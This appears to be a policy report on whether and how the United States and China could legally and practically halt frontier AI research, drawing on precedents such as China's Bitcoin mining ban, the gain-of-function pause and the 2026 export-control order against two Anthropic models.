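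| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July–August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

The first five figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which collected data on miners' locations from companies that pool their computing power. Rauchs (2021) found in *Geographic shift* that the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, so large mines evidently shut down almost at once.

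Mining in China probably never fell to zero, however. In September the measured Chinese hashrate jumped to 30 exahashes (30 billion billion guesses) per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *Bitcoin mining* (2022), considered it unlikely that miners had built so much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many had never stopped, and had routed their traffic through foreign servers until they felt safer. They spread their machines over small sites and used electricity from outside the public grid.

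Other miners moved abroad. The American share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8 per cent in April 2021 to 35.4 per cent in August. Rauchs had earlier documented that Chinese miners already moved their machines each year from Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. By December the world's hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record high.

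Later figures are less certain. The newer *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, by Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, relies on a survey of 49 mining firms and, as CoinGeek points out, has no data on China's share. The last two figures in the table are therefore estimates from a company that sells services to miners, published in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026). They put China third in the world five years after the ban, with enforcement in Xinjiang still reducing its underground capacity. China's hashrate in 2026 was almost four times its September 2021 level, but the number of machines may not have grown, because newer ones are much faster.

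The ban caused only part of the fall from 75.5 to 12.2 per cent, since much of that decline came before June 2021. The ban worked well against large mines but poorly against small ones.

A ban on AI training would be easier to enforce than China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in one respect, because training is harder to spread across many sites. Each mining computer makes its guesses separately, so miners can spread their machines over hundreds of sheds. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together. Running finished models is easier to spread out, because separate machines can serve separate users. Better methods for distributed training would make training easier to spread out too.

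Venezuela shows another weakness of such bans. It reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, but Philpot estimates that its hashrate rose by about 20 per cent between March and June. This is probably because the state does most of the mining itself and enforces the ban only against private operators.

### The American pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two research teams published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with existing federal funding or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected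 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of individual projects.

Privately funded work remained legal, as did work in foreign laboratories without American money and research on other pathogens. Anyone could still read the two papers from 2012.

The federal government had considerable power over virologists because it paid for much of their research. It has no such power over the leading AI companies, which rely on private investors and customers, so a similar funding pause in AI would mainly affect universities. Exemptions would also be a problem. Officials could exempt virus research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and almost any frontier AI developer could claim that its work was essential to national security.

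The case resembles AI more closely in how hard it is to define the research being restricted. Officials had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous before anyone had done it. Officials regulating AI would face the same problem with a new training method.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Chinese rules dating from 2003 already forbade such work, but carried no criminal penalty of their own. He Jiankui worked with a small team and forged ethics documents. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him. The public found out when a journalist discovered the trial in a Chinese registry, shortly before he planned to announce it.

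In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the researcher behind the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. A law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime. The state could punish He severely once it knew what he had done, but it had not found out in time to stop him.

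He Jiankui's gene-editing project resembles small-scale AI research, in which a few skilled people with ordinary equipment can work unnoticed and colleagues who know about the work may keep quiet. An AI researcher could be even harder to catch than He, who needed patients and a clinic and wanted to be famous. The gene-editing experiment affected three children, but a forbidden algorithm could help every developer who read about it, so punishing its inventor afterwards would achieve little.

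### How common is restraint?

Governments and scientists have held back valuable technologies more often than many people assume. States abandoned most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempted treaty against them had failed. The American government cancelled work on nuclear-powered aircraft after years of development because of cost and risk. Biologists agreed at the Asilomar conference in 1975 not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Such cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they abandoned. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

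Restraint had many causes, however, and a government can't produce all of them by law. Some projects were too expensive or less useful than the alternatives. Bureaucratic rivalry stopped others. These cases show that technologies are not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that a state can stop a technology its companies and armed forces badly want.

AI also lacks several features that made earlier technologies easier to restrain. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, earned nothing until it flew, and a single government was paying for it. AI developers can sell each new model while they work on the next, and many companies in several countries are competing to do so. Once someone has published a model, copying it costs almost nothing.

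The ease of copying models is a weaker objection to a ban on frontier training than to a ban on existing models. Anyone can copy a published model, but training a better one still takes a vast amount of hardware and electricity. Enriching uranium similarly requires large plants and scarce equipment as well as knowledge. This similarity will weaken if algorithmic progress allows developers to train such models at small sites.

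## The United States: wide powers, legal limits and divided government

The President of the United States can stop exports, block foreign transactions in an emergency and direct companies to serve national defence. Each of these powers depends on something other than AI research itself, such as a foreign customer, a defence need or a federal contract. Training a model in an American data centre, with private money and American staff, may involve none of these. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that several existing executive powers could support parts of a licensing system for frontier AI, but that a complete system would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

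### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its fastest way to restrict AI. The department's regulations list more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. These items can include software and data, and showing controlled software to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

The department can also control activities that the list does not mention. Americans need a licence to support the development of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and support includes any job or contract that they know may help. If officials think that an activity carries such a risk, they can send the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022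 about chip sales to China and Russia.

Published material is generally exempt from export control, including most university research and open-source software. Model weights that a developer has already posted are also largely exempt. The regulations do not cover work that Americans do among themselves. The department could still disrupt a training run by barring foreign nationals from the unfinished model and its code, because the leading laboratories recruit worldwide. Such an order might slow the work a great deal, but the remaining staff could lawfully continue.

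### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers at Amazon then used Fable 5 to get information on conducting a cyberattack.

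Anthropic received the government's letter on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

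Negotiations followed, and on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and passed them to a weaker model. Pressure on developers continued after the order ended, as the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

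The episode is good evidence that the executive can act fast, without a raid, a court order or a new regulation, and that a leading company will obey. Within hours of receiving one letter, Anthropic withdrew a model that it said had hundreds of millions of users, although it thought the order was a mistake.

The directive was also easy to enforce. Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers, so officials did not have to find or inspect anything. The case therefore offers little evidence about whether the government could discover a training run that a company wanted to hide. The directive did not restrict training. Foreign employees lost access to two useful research tools, but Anthropic could keep working on a successor throughout the 18 days, so the directive constrained the use of AI without halting research.

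The government never published the directive, so its legal basis is uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it was most likely an "is informed" letter under the 2018 Act. Such letters usually concern particular foreign buyers and weapons of mass destruction, but the directive covered every foreign national in the world. Anthropic understood that it concerned a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

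Anthropic itself objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It argued that applying this standard to every frontier developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The controls ended before any court had ruled on the directive's legality, which remains unsettled.

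### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. According to *Existing Authorities*, this law was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

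The memorandum suggests that a president could use the Act to make American laboratories pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. A harsher use would be to ban imports of advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. This would slow the growth of American computing power but leave chips already in the country in use. The Act exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and nobody knows whether a court would treat a model's weights as informational material.

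The Supreme Court's recent tariff ruling makes ambitious uses of the Act riskier. President Trump had relied on the Act to impose tariffs on most of the world, and the Court struck down the core of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, connects the ruling with the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, judges expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency holds a power of vast economic or political importance, and a power to stop AI research would surely count as one.

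Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to close data centres. It lets the President, in war or a national emergency, close or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. The definition arguably covers most computers and servers, but the government would be asking judges to accept that a provision about radio beacons gives it authority over a trillion-dollar industry. No president has used the section, and the memorandum doubts that one will use it for AI.

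### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the President broad authority over industry for national defence. Title I has two main parts. The priorities power lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, and officials use it regularly. The allocations power lets the President distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. A company that disobeys an order commits a crime.

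In theory, the President could use allocations to build a partial licensing system. *Existing Authorities* describes two versions, in which the government would either reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety requirements or order companies that didn't to put different work ahead of dangerous frontier models. Either would be unprecedented. According to the memorandum, no president has used the allocations power since the Cold War, though Rozenshtein mentions that the Trump and Biden administrations both redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Even on his account, officials were trying to get more of a product to the people who needed it, not to end an industry's main activity.

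The Act also requires the President, before controlling a material in the civilian market, to find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise obtain enough without causing serious hardship. AI chips might meet this test in a shortage, but a president who wanted them to sit idle would find it harder to argue that they were essential to defence.

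Title VII would be more useful for finding AI research. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering power to order developers to report on large training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Trump rescinded that order, but a later president could issue a similar one without Congress. Another section protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. According to the memorandum, such an agreement could include a pause or an agreed pace for scaling up training runs. This could help competitors that want to slow down together but fear prosecution as a cartel. A company that preferred to continue could decline to sign.

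Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap spending law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) that extended them to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In October the administration announced that it would use the Act to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). Without another extension, the President will lose most of the Act's powers in December.

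A longer renewal may come with tighter limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but confine the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

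### Secrecy orders, consumer law and federal money

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if its publication would harm national security. Officials can renew the order each year, and an inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. The Act applies to inventions described in patent applications, so an AI company can avoid it by treating a new training method as a trade secret, and an academic can avoid it by publishing without seeking a patent. A secrecy order also does not stop the inventor's own research, so a laboratory could go on improving the method in secret.

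The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has reached settlements that forced companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. It could argue that reckless development of frontier models is also an "unfair" practice. But it would have to sue companies one at a time, on a theory that courts have not accepted. *Existing Authorities* describes the approach as a stopgap at best.

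Federal money gives the government more leverage. Courts let the President attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection with economical and efficient purchasing. He has less freedom over grants because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. Congress defends that power even in small matters. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that the stopgap law also blocks, until 11 December, the administration's proposed changes to the rules for federal financial assistance.

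A developer could escape such conditions by giving up federal money, as virologists with private funding could during the pause on gain-of-function research. The government could close this gap by forbidding its contractors to do business with any developer that ignored the conditions. *Existing Authorities* calls this novel and aggressive but says it would probably survive in court. It could be very powerful because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. A contract clause that made them choose between the government and an unlicensed developer could leave the developer without computing power. But the more severe the clause's effects, the less it would look like a rule about efficient purchasing.

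### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government tried a milder version of this in 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case for changing the terms of sale of an existing product, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain the model, because that would look like a demand for a new product.

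The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in defence work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
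| Early ruling | March: judge suspends the designation | April: judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August: unlawful | September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic. She objected, DW reported in March, that officials seemed to be punishing the company for its public criticism. In August she wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also pointed out that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would be unlikely to do if it feared sabotage.

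The Washington court applied the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The company's motives were irrelevant because the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not to its advocacy of AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

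Both cases concerned government purchasing, and neither designation prevented Anthropic from training models or selling them to other customers. But the rulings suggest how courts might treat an order to halt AI research. Two similar statutes produced opposite results because their wording differed, so a government that relied on a vague old law would risk losing in court. An order against one outspoken company would also be easier to attack as retaliation than a rule for every developer.

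The government got much of what it wanted before the final rulings. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk (2026). Developers could likewise lose months of work to an unlawful halt before winning in court, unless a judge suspended the halt at the start, as Lin did with one designation.

### Speech, property and the courts

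The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, which can include computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence because its rules treated encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. She also found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a type of rule that courts rarely allow because it prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards.

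In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with the trial judge. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline and did not have to justify a refusal to a court. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules first, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The 1999 opinion was also narrow, since the judges expressly declined to hold that all software was expressive.

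A ban on publishing better training algorithms would face the *Bernstein* objection directly, because researchers explain algorithms to one another in papers and source code. The ban might survive if the danger were grave and the statute clear. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication had printed similar information.

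*Existing Authorities* suggests that the argument for restricting model weights may be stronger than for source code, because weights instruct a computer but nobody can read them. Limits on large training runs should be easier still to defend. A rule limiting how many chips a company may use, and for how long, regulates an industrial activity, and courts apply a less demanding test when such a rule affects speech only incidentally. Companies could reply that they exercise editorial judgement when they train a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far this principle extends. On balance, the First Amendment probably gives the least protection to large training runs, which are also the easiest kind of AI research for inspectors to find.

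The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow due process when it deprives people of property, which usually means giving them notice and a fair chance to respond. In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, so this requirement would be unlikely to prevent a halt. The amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Courts usually let it restrict the use of property without compensation, unless the restriction goes too far. Owners of idle data centres would sue, and American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment, so even a small chance of losing would be a serious financial risk for the government. But the usual remedy is money, so the halt could continue while the owners pursued their claims.

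Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can also set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from this review, so a company challenging an export order would have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. This helps explain why the Commerce Department can move so quickly, and why a president in a hurry would probably choose export controls even where they fit the problem badly.

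### What Congress would have to enact

No federal statute grants a power to forbid private research that has no foreign or federal connection, but Congress could pass one under its constitutional authority over interstate commerce. It would have to define the forbidden work and give an agency the inspectors, access and budget to enforce the ban. Short deadlines for the agency's decisions and quick access to a judge would answer some of the objections in *Bernstein* if the law covered publications.

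Congress has imposed stricter controls on a technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the sole owner of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The government had built the whole industry during the war, so there were no large private owners to oppose the law. AI developers and their suppliers, by contrast, include several of the richest companies in the world.

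A bill needs a majority in each house and, in practice, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If the President vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, two years before Trump's term ends. If that Congress wanted to halt AI research and Trump did not, supporters would need votes from both parties, since no party has held two-thirds of both houses since the 1960s. A president who wanted a halt that Congress opposed would have to rely on existing powers.

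Congress struggles even with routine legislation. When it left for the 2026 election, the House had passed only three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. The Senate had also failed to start debate on the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500, however, Congress has passed a defence bill 65 years in a row, and this year's negotiations include AI. A limit on AI would have a better chance of passing as part of a bill like this than on its own. Its chances would be better still after a serious accident, when legislators might be willing to act within weeks.

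Congress can also weaken a halt without repealing it, by using the next spending bill to deny funding for the programme, including its inspectors' salaries.

### State laws and electricity

American states can forbid dangerous activities on their territory without showing a link to foreign trade or defence. So far, they have used this power mainly to demand information about frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates the largest developers. Neither law stops anyone from training a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill that would have barred developers from starting to train a model unless they could shut it down completely.

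A state that banned frontier training would struggle to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but if California banned large training runs, they could continue them on rented chips in another state, such as Texas, and might eventually move their staff as well. Courts could also strike down a state law that placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce, and Congress could override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on such laws by 99 votes to one in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

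States have more practical control over data centres through the electricity supply. Federal regulators oversee wholesale sales and transmission between states, while the states regulate retail supply and approve most new power plants and lines. Texas is unusually independent because its main grid is largely separate from the country's other grids. A 2025 Texas law requires new large users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Texas has also paused data-centre connections.

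Such a pause is simple to enforce, because a utility can refuse to connect a building without knowing what the chips inside will do. For the same reason, it is an imprecise way to control AI research, because it blocks data centres meant for company email as well as those meant for training runs. Data centres that are already connected can keep running, and a developer can install its own generators or build in another state. Over time, however, a pause by many states would limit the growth of computing power. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that a frontier developer without new sites would soon fall behind.

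The federal government could take over some of this control. In September 2026 senators from both parties proposed a bill that would expand federal authority over interstate transmission lines and make data centres pay the transmission costs their demand creates. The bill's main purpose is to speed up construction.

### An administration that does not want to slow AI

President Trump has shown little interest in using these powers to slow AI research. In September 2026, while leading executives were urging caution, he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to police themselves (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed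 accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment itself does not give Clayton new powers over private companies, so he would have to work through existing laws. It may still help a later government if the Force learns what the laboratories are doing and hires people who understand the work.

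The accord and the President's promise show what this administration wants now, but they don't reliably predict how it would act in a crisis. In an executive order in early June 2026, Trump praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Before mid-June, his Commerce Secretary had reportedly sent Anthropic the broadest restriction that any American government had placed on an AI model.

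## China: few legal limits, uneven enforcement and strong reasons to continue

China's leaders could forbid a class of AI research without bargaining with an opposition party or defending the order before independent judges, but they have published no such order. Evidence on whether they could enforce one comes from how they have treated AI products, chip purchases and companies in other industries. Much of this evidence is indirect, because officials often give companies instructions in private and rarely explain them.

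### Who could order a halt

The Communist Party makes the main decisions, and state bodies turn them into rules. Xi Jinping heads the Party, the armed forces and a Party commission on cyberspace. The commission's office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead government regulator of AI products. Another Party commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy through the Ministry of Science and Technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue national regulations. The National People's Congress passes laws, and its full session has never rejected a bill.

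Some of the ministries that would have to carry out a halt exist to promote the industry. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after technology companies. Both signed the 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) alongside the CAC. Outsiders can't see how these bodies settle disagreements, but a halt to frontier research would disrupt so many of their plans that the order would probably have to come from Xi and the few leaders around him.

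### What the law covers

Chinese officials have several legal instruments for controlling AI, but most of them apply to products and not to research.

| Instrument | What it lets officials do | Does it reach research on an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules, 2022 | Make influential online services register their algorithms | No |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Inspect and suspend services offered to the public | No |
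| Data Security Law, 2021 | Review any handling of data that may affect national security | Possibly, because training uses data |
| Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised 2021 | Act against research that harms national security or the public interest | Yes, but only in general terms |
| Ethics review rules, 2023 | Require institutions to review sensitive research and stop it if necessary | Yes, for some kinds of AI |
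| Export controls | Refuse permission to send listed technology abroad | No, unless the research needs a transfer abroad |

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice this is a licence, because officials test a model before the public can use it. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

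Article 2 of the measures exempts research by excluding companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. The drafters evidently intended this exemption. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public. The final version dropped "develops" and added the exemption.

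A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size and use it to help build a successor without breaking these rules, as long as it keeps the model from the public. If a company offers a service and refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend the service, but the measures do not mention stopping the training of the next model.

The rules still give officials some influence over research. Providers have to explain their training data and how their algorithms work if inspectors ask. Nearly every leading Chinese developer runs a public chatbot, so the CAC can already question these companies, and it could hold up a company's next release if the company refused a private request about research. The research exemption reflects what regulators wanted in 2023, and they could easily remove it. The CAC published the draft rules in April of that year and the final text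 in July, without a vote in any legislature.

Other laws already allow intervention in research itself. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress prohibits research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics, which is broad enough to cover almost any AI project that the leadership considered dangerous. Under the Data Security Law, officials can review data handling on national security grounds, and their decision is final. This power might extend to training runs, since training a large model consists largely of processing data, but nobody has publicly tested this. The ethics rules come closest to ordinary supervision of research. They require an additional review by outside experts for certain projects, including those on highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health, but committees set up by the research institutions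 themselves do most of the reviewing.

None of these instruments limits training compute or gives an agency a detailed procedure for halting AI research. China has no comprehensive AI law, though The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. The ministries are adding rules for particular products. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a May 2026 policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, that requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Officials have also started to draft a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Such a standard would constrain developers' work without halting it, though a developer that could not meet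 it might have to delay a product.

### What officials have stopped so far

China's university entrance examination offers a small test of how quickly companies can switch off AI services. More than 13 million students registered for the examination in June 2025. During test hours, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped answering questions about photographs to prevent cheating. No order requiring this is public. Officials probably asked for it, since competitors are unlikely to have disabled the same feature at the same hours by chance, but the companies may also have feared being blamed for a cheating scandal. The shutdown affected one use of finished models for a few days, and the companies could continue training new ones.

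The rules on human-like AI services had a more lasting effect. A draft from December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required them, for example, to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to withdraw human-like agents that users could customise, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The companies gave up products before the deadline, which is good evidence that they take the CAC seriously. But the models behind those products remained lawful, as did research on better ones. The rules may discourage research on artificial companions by making them less profitable.

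Officials have interfered more directly with the supply of chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials seem to have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. These instructions left developers with fewer chips for research, at least until Chinese factories could supply replacements, but did not forbid any research.

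DeepSeek's experience suggests that such pressure can slow a frontier developer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the report is right, the state accidentally delayed one of China's most important AI projects while trying to make the country more self-sufficient.

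The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them. Around the same time, there were reports that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures were meant to keep valuable knowledge in China. They did not stop research, and they probably helped Chinese laboratories retain staff.

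The same controls would also help China enforce a halt. Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining, and AI researchers could do the same if China banned their work. A state that can stop people at the airport can prevent much of this, but it would have to act before the best-known researchers left, and those already living abroad could stay there.

Moving an AI company abroad may not free it from Chinese government control. The Chinese founders of Manus, which develops AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy the company that December. China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase. The decision concerned who could own the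 company and its technology, and did not require Manus to stop developing agents.

### Could the state simply stop the work?

China's legal system offers considerable support for the claim that an authoritarian government could end AI research at will. A developer can sue an agency over an individual decision, but no court can strike down a national regulation. Judges work under the Communist Party's leadership, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly condemned judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. The speech and property claims that could delay a halt in the United States would therefore have little chance in China if the top leadership supported the order.

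The Party is also present inside the companies. Its rules call for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and the law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. The state also has a board seat at some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. These links give officials ways to pass on instructions and hear about large projects. It is less clear how well a laboratory's Party branch understands the research, or whether its members, mostly employees, would report a project their jobs depended on.

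State-owned companies run the electricity grid and the main telecommunications networks. If a developer ignored an order, officials could cut off power to its data centre without sending in an inspector.

The Chinese government can move quickly against a company, as it did in 2021 against Didi, a taxi-hailing company. Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June, apparently against the CAC's wishes. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review two days later, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, though existing customers could still use the service. A year later the CAC fined Didi about eight billion yuan, and in January 2023 it let the company sign up new users again.

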